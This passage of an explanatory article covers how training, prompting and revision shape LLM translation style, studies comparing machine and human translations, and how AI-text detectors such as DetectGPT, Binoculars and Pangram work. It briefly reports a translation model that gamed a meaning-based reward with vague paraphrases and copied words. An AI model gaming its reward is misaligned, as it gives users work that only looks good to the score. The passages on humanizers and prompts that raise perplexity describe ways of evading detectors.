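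However, low perplexity does not guarantee good style. The correlation between perplexity and the experts' highlighting was only 0.34 for Chinese and 0.21 for English. A filter based on perplexity may remove original metaphors along with clumsy literal phrases, because both are unexpected. Training on the remaining data could reduce literalness but increase stylistic smoothing.

The two effects can occur in the same sentence. The translation "He walked to the station. She walked after him" follows the German structure closely but replaces two more specific verbs with "walked". Literal phrasing tends to make a text less predictable and common words tend to make it more predictable, so the text's average predictability score could look normal even when both traces are present.

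### Training that rewards quality scores

Newer translation models often go through a further training stage that makes translations scored highly by other programs more likely. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open family of translation models whose training used such scores twice. To build the training data, Google had its Gemini 2.5 Flash model translate each selected text 128 times and picked the best results with MetricX, a program that estimates translation quality. After supervised training, Google rewarded the models using MetricX and four other scores, which came from a model that marks errors, overlap with the reference translations, a judge of naturalness and a general reward for other abilities.

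This could increase stylistic smoothing. If MetricX scores "quickly" even slightly above "swiftly" in otherwise identical translations, picking the best of 128 will almost always select "quickly". The naturalness judge penalises passages that do not sound like a native speaker's, which should reduce literalness. But the judge is an LLM, a version of the model in training, so it may rate LLM habits as natural. Google reports better quality scores in all 55 language pairs it tested but no measure of stylistic variety, so the effect on style is a hypothesis.

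Rewards can change style in ways that developers do not intend. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for a meaning-based score learned to raise it with vague paraphrases or words copied from the source. The paper therefore adds BLEU to the reward to keep the model close to the reference wording. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) similarly bases half the reward on overlap with a reference translation and half on MetricX. If the references are bland or too literal, rewarding overlap with them may reinforce those traits.

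Developers can also reward variety more directly. In *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024) rewarded an English-to-Dutch literary translation system for both naturalness and preserving content. Its translations gained a richer vocabulary and more of the properties of human writing without losing accuracy.

### What the prompt allows

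The user's instructions also affect how far a model departs from the source. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a plain translation, for a fluent and accurate translation in the typical style of the target language, and for a polished version of its own plain translation. From German to English, 50% of documents were significantly unnatural with the plain request, 53% with the style request and 42% after polishing. From English to Chinese, the figures were 43%, 35% and 25%. GPT-4 could evidently write more naturally than it did when translating directly, but asking for the target language's typical style helped only from English to Chinese.

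Polishing works because it restores some of the model's freedom of phrasing. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine LLMs translate literary texts in seven language pairs and then improve their own drafts. The models typically changed 25 to 40% of the words when they revised one segment at a time, usually a sentence, but often fewer than 5% when they revised about 2,000 words at once.

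In these revisions, words with high model uncertainty in the draft were no more likely to change than any others. Tan and colleagues also calculated the probability that DeepSeek-V3, one of the models, assigned to its translations before and after revision. Four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision made the text more typical as prose but less typical as a translation of its source. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.057 with only the translation as input, but fell by 0.175 when the input also included the source.

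Professional translators saw a similar difference. When they had a preference between DeepSeek-V3's draft and its revision, they found the revision more fluent 97.5% of the time and more accurate 76.1% of the time. For accuracy in German, they preferred the revision in only 14 of 27 cases. Tan and colleagues conclude that revision moves a text towards the wording the revising model tends to produce. Revision could therefore bring an LLM's habitual wording back into a translation, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured quality and probability rather than stock phrases.

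Pasting a finished translation into a new chat for polishing is riskier than asking for a professional-sounding translation from the start, because the model in the new chat doesn't have the original. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its drafts without the source, its accuracy score fell by 3.8 points, despite an instruction not to change the meaning.

More detailed instructions do not necessarily lead a model to rewrite the text. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Spanish news translated into Chinese, one prompt was modelled on a translation brief, the note that tells a human translator what a text is for and who will read it. Its translations received the highest quality ratings from human evaluators and had the fewest major errors of style.

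Google recommends prompting TranslateGemma to convey the meaning and nuances of the original and to produce only the translation. LessWrong's moderators recommend word-for-word translation, which leaves the model even less freedom. This should prevent most added phrases, but it may make the English stiff.

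## What studies find in machine-translated text

If training and decoding smooth an LLM's translations or keep them too close to the original, they should differ from human translations of the same texts. Researchers compare the two using a few measures of variety and literalness.

### Measuring variety and literalness

The simplest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "He walked to the station. She walked after him" has nine words, eight of them different, so its ratio is 8/9, or 0.89. "He shuffled to the station. She trudged after him" has nine different words and a ratio of 1.

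The ratio falls as a text gets longer because words such as "the" are repeated. Adding "The station was closed" to the second version brings it to 13 words, 11 of them different, and lowers its ratio to 0.85. The more varied translation now scores below the less varied one only because it is longer.

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) corrects for this. A program recalculates the type-token ratio after every word. When the ratio falls to 0.72, the program counts one stretch and starts again from the next word. It then divides the number of words by the number of stretches, counting an unfinished stretch at the end as a fraction. The program does this once forward and once backward through the text, and MTLD is the average of the two results. An MTLD of 100 means the text typically runs for 100 words before repetition lowers the ratio to 0.72.

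Syntactic variety is the range of sentence patterns in a text. To measure it, a program labels each word with its part of speech, then counts how many different sequences of labels occur and how evenly the text uses them. The two versions of the station example have identical part-of-speech sequences, so this measure would not detect the loss of the two German verbs.

In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) combine several measures of a translation's closeness to its source into one index. One of the measures they tested links each source word to its counterpart in the translation and counts how often the links cross. Fewer crossings mean a more literal translation. For example, the German sentence *Gestern kaufte Anna ein Buch* is literally "Yesterday bought Anna a book". "Yesterday Anna bought a book" has one crossing,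 because the verb and the subject change places. "Anna bought a book yesterday" has five, because the link for "yesterday" also crosses the other four.

Another measure compares the order of the parts of speech in the two sentences. The score is twice the length of the longest sequence of labels that occurs in the same order in both, allowing gaps, divided by the total number of labels. The first translation shares four labels in order with the German, so it scores 2 × 4/10, or 0.8. The second shares three and scores 0.6.

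### How rich the vocabulary is

Like Vanmassenhove's team, Antonio Toral argued in 2019 that machine translations have a poorer vocabulary than human ones. He also studied post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, and called the result "exacerbated translationese". Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) note in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* that post-edited text can resemble machine output more than unaided human translation does. An author who carefully corrects an LLM's translation may therefore leave much of its style in place. Post-editing also complicates research, because a supposedly human translation may have started as a machine's draft.

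Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, repeated the comparison using LLMs. They took 1,000 English sentences each from news, literature and poetry and had four models translate them into Dutch. The models were three LLMs (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Jamba 1.5) and mBART, an older translation model that takes no instructions.

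| | Human text | mBART | Jamba | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News, MTLD | 103.2 | 97.2 | 103.9 | 100.8 | 104.2 |
| Literature, MTLD | 131.4 | 117.0 | 127.0 | 127.6 | 132.5 |
| Poetry, MTLD | 182.6 | 122.8 | 152.2 | 159.2 | 162.4 |
| News, type-token ratio | 0.232 | 0.211 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| Literature, type-token ratio | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.207 | 0.208 |
| Poetry, type-token ratio | 0.338 | 0.270 | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.303 |

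In news and literature, the three LLMs stayed within about 4% of the human text on both measures, sometimes above and sometimes below. The older model had the lowest score in every row. The LLMs fell well short only in poetry, where their MTLD was 11 to 17% lower. But the Dutch poems were the originals, and the models were translating human-made English versions back into Dutch. A human translator working from the same English might also have used a narrower vocabulary than the poet.

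A rich vocabulary within one text does not guarantee variety across many texts. A human translation usually reflects one person's habits, while a model has learned from many writers and may well use a wider vocabulary than any one of them. Yet a model that translates ten novels may favour the same words in all of them, whereas ten human translators would each favour different ones. Shterionov and colleagues raise this problem but could not measure it because they had only one human version of each sentence.

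They also found that in all three domains, GPT-4o's translations scored highest for quality, but DeepSeek's had a more varied vocabulary, as measured by MTLD.

*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) compares 600 film and television subtitles translated by a person, by GPT-5 and by OPUS-MT, a small NMT system. The type-token ratios were 0.350 for the human translations, 0.348 for GPT-5 and 0.330 for OPUS-MT. The human versions were also the longest, which would normally lower their ratio. They are not typical translations, because the annotator who wrote them chose lines where OPUS-MT sounded translated and then wrote more idiomatic alternatives. Even on these lines, a second annotator rated GPT-5's version as equal to the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%.

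One of the lines, about a house, is "It's got good bones". OPUS-MT translated the idiom word for word, and the result makes no sense in Swedish. GPT-5 translated it as a phrase meaning "it has good basic prerequisites", while the human translator wrote *Den har bra stomme*, "it has a good frame". GPT-5 kept the meaning but replaced the image with an abstraction, an example of stylistic smoothing.

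Kunz and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kong and Macken, which found that LLM translations were more varied than those of specialised translation systems, but that a classifier could still distinguish them from human translations almost perfectly. An LLM's vocabulary can evidently be about as rich as a human translator's and still differ from it.

### How literal the translations are

The evidence of literalness is more consistent. Marmonier and colleagues compared human translations of 960 English passages into 54 languages with translations of the same passages by two NMT systems and six LLMs. The LLMs were open models from the Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers excluded translations with poor automatic quality scores, because bad translations can distort measures of literalness. Even then, the human translations were significantly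 less literal than those of every system, although recent LLMs had narrowed the gap.

Marmonier and colleagues also asked the LLMs for a series of translations, each better than the last. The prompts mentioned only quality, yet each version was less literal than the one before. Translation scholars have long believed that the same thing happens when people revise. Tan's team similarly found that repeated revision moves a text away from its source.

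When revising human translations, human editors tended to change the literal passages, while LLMs tended to keep those and rewrite the idiomatic ones, even though most of the LLMs' edits made the wording less literal. Asking an LLM to improve a good human translation may therefore remove some of its most natural phrases.

Having the source sentence as input accounts for part of the literalness. Kunz and colleagues gave small LLMs the human and the OPUS-MT version of each subtitle and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability. With only the Swedish text, the instruction-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rated the human version more probable 58% of the time. This fell to 49% when the prompt also contained the English line and asked for a translation. Adding the five preceding English lines raised it to 57%. Context helped less when the human versions were compared with GPT-5's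 translations. Gemma rated the human version more probable 46% of the time without the English and 30% with it, and adding ten preceding lines barely changed the latter figure. These tests compare finished sentences, so they don't show what Gemma would have written itself, but they suggest that translating a document one isolated sentence at a time makes literal wording more likely.

### Recognising that a text is a translation

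Some classifiers distinguish translations from text originally written in the same language. They detect translationese in general, so a positive result does not show that a machine was involved.

Sizov and colleagues trained such classifiers on single sentences from the European Parliament. The classifier for human translations was right 79% of the time, and those for ten machine systems were right 83 to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Machine translations were thus easier to recognise, but much of the detectable signal was already present in human translations. LLMs had no consistent advantage over NMT systems. The translation-tuned LLM TowerInstruct and the NMT system NLLB both scored 83%, and DeepL and the LLM Aya both scored 86%.

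*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used much longer samples, of about 2,000 words and punctuation marks each. Its classifiers learned only from human originals and human translations, using features such as sentence length, common grammatical words and sequences of parts of speech. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on parliamentary text in German, Spanish, Greek and English, and 87.5% accurate on shorter Wikipedia extracts in Pashto.

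The team then had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B translate human texts. The classifiers labelled 92 to 100% of the output as translated in the four European languages, including about 93% in English. So the output still had the marks of translation, but the same classifiers would label almost any human translation the same way.

In a stricter test, Valentini and colleagues repeated the German and Spanish experiments with a version of the parliamentary corpus restricted to confirmed native speakers. In German, the classifier labelled 76% of Gemini's translations and 61% of Llama's as translated. It classified 96.7% of human text correctly, which, with equal numbers of originals and translations, means it recognised at least 93% of the human translations. By this measure, the LLMs' German looked less translated than the human translators'. In Spanish, the classifier labelled 90% of Gemini's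 translations and 88% of Llama's as translated, but its accuracy on human text was 88.5%, too low to show how they compare with human translations.

The study mainly aimed to examine what models write when they are not translating. Given the first sentence of a parliamentary statement in German, Gemini wrote continuations that the classifier labelled as translated 60% of the time, and Llama did so 38% of the time. In Spanish, the figures were 57% for Gemini and 35% for Llama. English continuations received the label less often, and almost never in the stricter test. The models may be working partly in English internally, or they may have learned from the large amount of translated text on the web, but Valentini and colleagues could not tell which.

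Human readers were much less sensitive to these traces. A native speaker who judged a small sample of sentences labelled none of Gemini's German ones as translated. This may be because readers notice an odd word more easily than a slight shortage of an ordinary one. The models mostly avoided *äußerst* ("extremely"), a strong sign of translated German, but they used *auch* ("also"), which is more frequent in original German, only about as often as translators do.

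In the Dutch study, Shterionov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of the five sources a sentence came from. It recognised human text better than the LLMs' output in news and poetry, but the advantage was smaller in literature. They had first removed the most common grammatical words, which is standard when sorting texts by topic but discards some of the best evidence of translation. The classifier's results therefore probably understate how different the texts are. When a program grouped the sentences without labels, nearly all the groups mixed human and machine text in similar proportions.

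### Telling machine translations from human ones

Human and machine translations are harder to tell apart because both contain translationese. In *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2026) use the source sentence to help distinguish them.

One detection method uses NLLB, Meta's open translation system. It feeds NLLB the source sentence and then the translation being tested, word by word, instead of having NLLB generate its own. At each word, NLLB's internal values reflect how that word relates to the source and to the words before it. A small neural network takes those values from a middle layer and estimates the probability that a person translated the sentence.

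The method works because machine translations are more predictable than human ones. In García-Romero and colleagues' data, NLLB consistently assigned machine translations lower perplexity, whichever system had produced them. For example, "quickly" is an expected translation of the German *schnell*, while "swiftly" is slightly surprising. A program needs the German text to detect that the translator had a more obvious choice.

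The researchers trained and tested the method on news sentences from 2008 to 2019, which predate chatbots. Each test contained equal numbers of human and machine translations, so guessing would again give 50%. Accuracy on single sentences was as follows when the same system produced the training and test translations:

| Languages | First NMT system | Second NMT system | Tower (LLM) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
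| German to English | Google 75.9% | DeepL 72.9% | 71.3% |
| Russian to English | Google 74.4% | DeepL 65.4% | 67.4% |
| English to German | MADLAD 72.3% | Opus 76.1% | 60.1% |
| English to Russian | MADLAD 74.0% | Opus 71.5% | 64.2% |
| German to Spanish | MADLAD 80.2% | Opus 75.1% | 71.7% |
| Spanish to German | MADLAD 77.0% | Opus 77.3% | 72.5% |

Classifiers were much more accurate when they had the source sentence as well as the translation. A classifier that had only the English was right 64% of the time on Google's German-to-English translations. A prize-winning detector of AI-written text did little better than guessing on any of these translations, even after retraining.

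Tower, the only LLM in the experiment, was the hardest system to recognise in five of the six language pairs. Its results were also the least stable. García-Romero and colleagues trained each classifier three times and reported the run that did best on a separate development set. For Tower's German-to-Spanish translations, accuracy in the three runs ranged from 51% to 72%, so in at least one run the classifier learned almost nothing.

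Accuracy usually falls when the translations come from a system the classifier wasn't trained on. The German-to-English classifier trained on Google's output dropped from 75.9% to about 70% on DeepL, Tower and M2M. The Russian-to-English one fell from 74.4% to 61.4% on DeepL. For Spanish to German, a classifier trained on the NMT system MADLAD reached only 63.1% on the LLM Tower, while one trained on Tower reached 76.5% on MADLAD. In that language pair, at least, the LLM's traces also appeared in NMT output, but the traces easiest to find in NMT output were often missing from the LLM's.

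Classifiers trained on several translation systems at once were generally slightly less accurate than those trained on the system being tested. Training on several languages usually helped, and a classifier could also work on a language it had not been trained on. One trained on Google's German-to-English translations was right 77% of the time on Google's translations from Finnish.

Yemanberhan and colleagues tested whether classifiers could detect translations by newer LLMs without seeing the source text. They trained multilingual classifiers on 110,000 examples, with machine translations from four smaller open models. The classifiers were highly accurate on new legislative sentences translated by the same four models. Their recall dropped sharply on medical and conversational texts, and on translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which had supplied training data.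 A classifier can therefore do very well in its developers' own test but miss most translations from the model an author actually uses.

The newer LLMs were also poor judges of translations. When Yemanberhan and colleagues asked them whether an English sentence was a human or a machine translation, the models usually answered "human", recognising 68 to 90% of the human translations but only 14 to 30% of the machine ones. On English legislation, GPT-5 recognised 74% of the human translations and 20% of the machine ones, an average of 47%, which is slightly worse than guessing. In Spanish the models recognised 56 to 60% of machine translations, but that fell to between 25 and 41% when the prompt included six labelled examples.

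Longer passages are easier to classify because faint traces in individual sentences add up. Yemanberhan and colleagues found that joining sentences into chunks of up to 300 tokens substantially improved the classifiers' performance on new systems and subjects, although the improvement varied. If a classifier is right about 71% of single sentences and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 sentences will be right about 99% of the time. In practice the real gain is smaller because the errors are not independent. For example, a translator's plain style may resemble machine output in every sentence.

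Yemanberhan and colleagues also found that better translations were harder to recognise as machine-made. Sizov and colleagues found no significant connection between a system's quality and how easily a classifier could recognise its output as translated. The two results are compatible, because higher quality may bring a machine's translation closer to a human translator's without making it closer to original prose.

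### Recovering the source language

Some traces come from the source language. In 2011, Koppel and Ordan showed that a classifier could recognise translated text and identify the language it had been translated from. They called the resulting varieties "dialects" of translationese.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, looked for such dialects in web pages that Google's LLM Gemma 3 27B had translated into English from 24 languages. Kunz trained a small language model on the translations from each language, then measured how well each model predicted the translations from the others. A model trained on translations from one language tended to do better on translations from a grammatically similar one. The correlation between grammatical similarity and perplexity was modest, at −0.25 for the smaller training sets and −0.23 for the larger ones, so similarity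 accounted for only about 5 or 6% of the variation.

Even this small effect may partly reflect subject matter, because the web pages were different in each language. The pages translated from Telugu, for instance, contained nearly twice as many personal names as a comparable English sample. Models trained on translations from Kannada and Tamil, which are spoken in neighbouring regions, predicted the Telugu collection better than other models did, perhaps because they had learned some of the same names. Translating the same documents from all 24 languages would remove this problem.

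Kunz's collections also had a narrower vocabulary than original English. In samples of equal size, the type-token ratio was 4.8% for English web pages and between 2.0% and 3.6% for the translations. Differences in content could again explain part of the gap, and the study included no human translations for comparison.

### Counting stock phrases

Stock phrases were not counted in any of these comparisons, and the measures used cannot show how often such phrases occur. Adding "a testament to" to a translation that does not otherwise contain "testament" can raise its type-token ratio. A classifier may recognise a translation from its grammatical words alone.

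Slator's prediction about translations draws on *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024), by Rafael Rivera Soto and colleagues. According to Slator, they found that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 kept recognisable styles even when prompted to imitate others, but Slator mentions no experiment on translations.

A paired test could settle the question by comparing four texts for each item: an original in another language, a human translation into English, an LLM's translation, and an English text that the same LLM writes freely on the same subject. For the free text, the model should receive only a title or one-line description, plus the genre and length, because it would paraphrase the original if it had the whole text.

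The researchers should fix the list of stock phrases in advance, using other texts by the same model, because a list drawn from the test texts would exaggerate the difference. The human translations should predate ChatGPT's release, so that no translator used it or picked up its vocabulary. Ideally they would also be unpublished, because the model may have been trained on published translations and partly reproduce them, which would make its own translations look more human than they otherwise would.

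Let *H* be the rate of stock phrases in the human translations, *L* the rate in the LLM's translations and *F* the rate in its free texts. The share of the model's habit that survives translation is then

(*L* − *H*) / (*F* − *H*)

Suppose stock phrases occur 2 times per 10,000 words in the human translations, 4 times in the LLM's translations and 22 times in its free texts. The LLM then exceeds the human rate by 2 when translating and by 20 when writing freely. The share is 2/20, or 10%, which would mean that the source text suppresses 90% of the excess. A share near zero would support the claim that LLMs do not add stock phrases when they translate, while a share near 100% would mean that they add as many as in free writing.

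Where the original calls for a phrase, as *subrayar* calls for "underscore", both translators may use it, which adds equally to *H* and *L*. Bilingual readers who do not know which version is which could check whether each remaining phrase is a showy synonym for something in the original or has no counterpart there.

The test would need a lot of text. At the rates in the example, 10,000 words of each kind would yield about 2 stock phrases from the human translators and 4 from the LLM, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 words of each, the expected counts are 20 and 40. If each phrase occurs independently, that difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. But phrases tend to cluster in particular documents, so many short texts would be better than a few long ones.

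Much of the material already exists. García-Romero and colleagues' German-to-English data contains about 11,700 source sentences with human translations, or roughly 230,000 words at 20 words per sentence. Researchers would have to add translations and free texts from a current model, and the human translations have been public long enough that the model may have seen them. Repeating the LLM translations with a request to "make it sound professional" would show how much of any effect comes from the prompt, and adding an NMT system would help separate the traits of chatbot text from those of machine translation in general.

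## How detectors decide that a text is machine-written

An AI-text detector usually works from a single document, without the original or a second version for comparison, whereas researchers who study AI translation can compare thousands of machine translations with human translations of the same sentences. The detector computes a score from the document and converts it into a label, usually by checking whether the score passes a threshold. Different kinds of detector measure different things, so they make different mistakes.

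### Perplexity

Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model doesn't write anything. A program feeds it the text and records the probability it gives to each word, based on the words before it. For a text of *L* words, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of word number *i*,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*L*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

Suppose a model gives the five words of "He walked to the station" the probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.01. Their natural logarithms add up to −11.5, or −2.3 per word, so the perplexity is exp(2.3), or 10. On average, the words were as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Replacing "walked" with "shuffled", which has a probability of 0.0005, raises the perplexity to 25 if the other four probabilities stay the same.

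The simplest statistical detector flags every text whose perplexity is below a threshold. The reasoning is that language models favour likely words when generating text, while people often choose unlikely ones. According to Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the original version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, also used "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text.

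Human-written text can have low perplexity. LLM training data contain many copies of the Declaration of Independence, so a model can predict nearly every word of it. If each word has a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is lower than a chatbot's own essays would normally score. Perplexity detectors also label the Bible and *Frankenstein* as AI-generated, according to *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), an explanation published by Pangram.

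Plain, formulaic prose also has low perplexity because it uses common words in common patterns. This affects technical writing and much writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* describes how Weixin Liang and colleagues tested this explanation on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, perplexity rose and the average false positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%.

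The opposite error occurs when a machine text is hard to predict without its prompt. A standard example is GPT-4's answer to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes both words likely, but a detector has only the answer, where the combination seems odd. *DACTYL* (2025) points out that users can raise perplexity as much as they like with prompts that combine words that rarely occur together.

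### Comparing a text with altered copies

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed comparing a text's probability with that of slightly altered copies. Their program blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and T5, a model trained to fill gaps, supplies replacements. The program does this up to 100 times. It then calculates the log-probability of the original and of every copy under the model suspected of writing the text:

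*d* = log *p*(original) − average log *p*(altered copies)

If the suspected model wrote the text, it mostly chose high-probability words, so replacing them usually makes the text less likely. In a human text, some replacements are more likely than the writer's words and others less likely, so the changes roughly cancel out. A machine text therefore tends to lie near a peak of the model's probability, where any small change lowers it. Mitchell and colleagues show that *d* approximates the curvature at that point, which is how sharply the log-probability falls in all directions.

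For example, suppose a text has a log-probability of −200, and its altered copies average −212 with a standard deviation of 4. Then *d* is 12, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score of 3. A human text with a log-probability of −230, whose copies average −229 with the same standard deviation, scores −0.25. The program flags texts that score above a threshold.

Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. DetectGPT reached 0.95 on news articles continued by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier statistical method.

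The standard version of DetectGPT needs probabilities from the model that wrote the text. ChatGPT did not provide them, and a user may not know which model to suspect. DetectGPT can use another model's probabilities instead, and research that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that small models work better for this than large ones.

The method is also slow because it must produce and score the altered copies. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao et al., 2023) avoids most of this work by comparing each word in the unaltered text with the alternatives a model predicts at that position.

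Even with either change, a detector can still mistake a famous human-written text for machine writing. Almost any edit to the opening of the Declaration of Independence makes it much less likely under a language model, a pattern typical of machine-written text.

### Binoculars

Hans and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, deal with the capybara problem by estimating how unpredictable the words should be in their context. Their detector runs two related models over the same text, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 7B. One is called the observer and the other the performer. At each position *i*, let *o*ᵢ(*v*) be the observer's probability for a word *v*, and *f*ᵢ(*v*) the performer's. The detector calculates

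*A* = −(1/*L*) × Σᵢ ln *f*ᵢ(actual word)

*C* = −(1/*L*) × Σᵢ Σᵥ *o*ᵢ(*v*) ln *f*ᵢ(*v*)

Binoculars score = *A*/*C*

*A* is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. *C*, the cross-perplexity, measures how improbable the observer model's predictions are according to the performer model. A low ratio of *A* to *C* means that the actual words are more predictable than the context would suggest, which the detector treats as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

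Suppose that at one position both models give "quickly" a probability of 0.6, "fast" 0.3 and "swiftly" 0.1. That position adds 0.90 to the sum for *C*. It adds 0.51 to the sum for *A* if the text has "quickly" there, and 2.30 if it has "swiftly". A text that nearly always has the most likely word will have a ratio well below 1. In the capybara story, the next word is hard for both models to predict, so *C* rises along with *A* and the ratio can stay low.

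Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars can also detect text from LLMs unrelated to its own two models. *SPADE* (2026) still uses Binoculars for comparison, with newer pairs of models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. *SPADE* also tests NTS, a 2026 method that scores a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference between the scores as its signal.

### How Pangram learns from examples

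To build a trained detector, developers give a neural network many texts labelled as human-written or machine-written and adjust it until its output matches the labels. They don't specify which differences it should use, so it may learn any difference between the two groups, including irrelevant ones. If the human texts are mostly restaurant reviews and the machine texts are mostly essays, the network can score well in training by recognising reviews.

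Emi and Spero's 2024 report describes how Pangram tries to prevent this. They collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, so little AI text could be among them. The collection was uneven, with 15 million reviews and 7 million books but only 23,000 pieces of student writing. They set aside 4 million documents for testing.

For each human document used in training, an LLM writes a "synthetic mirror", a machine text on the same topic and of about the same length. For a review, the prompt gives the business, the star rating and the number of words. For an essay, an LLM first suggests a title for the human version and then writes a new essay with that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the human text so that the style is closer. The developers remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the network might otherwise learn to recognize little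 else.

Adding more random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples for each kind of text. Even with a million examples in total, accuracy stayed below 98%. Most pairs were so easy that the network soon got them right and learned nothing more from them.

Emi and Spero therefore ran the trained network on the large collection of human documents and selected some of those it wrongly flagged, up to 10,000 for most kinds of text. An LLM wrote a mirror for each one. They added both versions to the training data, retrained the network, and repeated the process for as long as it helped. The training data could then include a stiff, repetitive human-written product review alongside a machine-written review of the same product, so the network had to distinguish them by something other than stiffness. On the documents set aside for testing, the overall false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

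This procedure looks only for human texts that the detector wrongly flags. In *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) applied the same idea to machine texts. They took the AI examples on which the detector made the largest errors from the training part of RAID, a public collection for testing detectors, and retrained the detector on them together with their human counterparts.

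The LLM supplies both the content and the wording of a mirror, but mainly the wording of a translation, so training on mirrors does not determine how the network will score a translation.

*Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) examined what Pangram's network had learned by version 3.3.2. By then the detector was an LLM retrained to classify text instead of writing it, and it did not calculate perplexity or burstiness.

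The researchers recorded the network's internal values as texts passed through its layers, then trained a simple classifier on the values from each layer. The classifier for layer 2 distinguished human from machine text 83% of the time. The one for layer 24 was always right, although the test included only 100 documents. The layer 2 result fits with the fact that simple word counts already work fairly well.

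The network received no labels showing which model wrote each machine text, but another classifier could identify the model family from the network's internal values with up to 91% accuracy. Guessing among the six families would be right about 17% of the time.

Masrour and colleagues also tested output from "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Inside the network, these texts formed a group separate from both ordinary AI text and human text. But the final score places every document on a single scale from human to AI, and the humanized texts scored inconsistently. The network might likewise separate translations internally from essays by people and by chatbots, yet give them scores that don't show the difference.

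### Measuring how much a model edited

An OpenAI study that Pangram cites found that in about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to modify their own text. A detector with only two labels, human and AI, cannot classify such text well, so Pangram's researchers developed EditLens, which scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The company built the method into Pangram 3.0 in December 2025.

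To create training examples for EditLens, its developers have LLMs edit human texts in different ways. They compare the two versions of each text to calculate how much of the original remains. In simplified form, if 80 of 100 phrases in the edited version closely match phrases in the original, the amount of editing is 0.2. EditLens learns to estimate this number from the edited version alone.

Word overlap has no obvious meaning for a translation. A German novel and a faithful English translation share hardly any words, so by this measure the translation would count as completely rewritten.

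EditLens also responds to stock phrases in edited text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 21 times as often and "additionally" 6 times as often. The study's 14 measures of style did not include such phrases, but EditLens has the full text and can use them. For an EditLens model built on Llama, the study classified text scoring below 0.16 as human, text scoring above 0.63 as AI-generated and anything in between as edited.

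A single score can describe very different kinds of editing. *MixDetect* (2026) measures the share of a text that a model edited and the intensity of the editing separately, then multiplies them to get the overall amount of editing. If a model heavily rewrote one fifth of an essay, the score might be 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. Light changes to nearly the whole essay could produce the same score, as 0.9 × 0.2. *MixDetect* estimates a score for every word and can combine these into a score for the whole text. Its overall scores rank texts in much the same order as those of EditLens, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 in two sets of tests.

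### Labels for parts of a document

According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), version 2 of Pangram divides a text into segments, gives each one a probability of being AI-written, and then calculates an overall score and label. For long texts it uses a sliding window that moves forward by less than its own length at each step, so neighbouring windows overlap.

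Suppose a detector's window covers 300 words and moves 150 words at a time. If a human essay contains one machine-written paragraph of 100 words, the paragraph never fills more than a third of a window. The surrounding human text may hide the paragraph, or the paragraph may raise the scores of nearby human sentences. A reader of Pangram's Substack newsletter reported writing a few lines and having ChatGPT continue them, after which the detector labelled the whole text as AI. Informal trials described in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) also suggest that a detector's output may depend on context.

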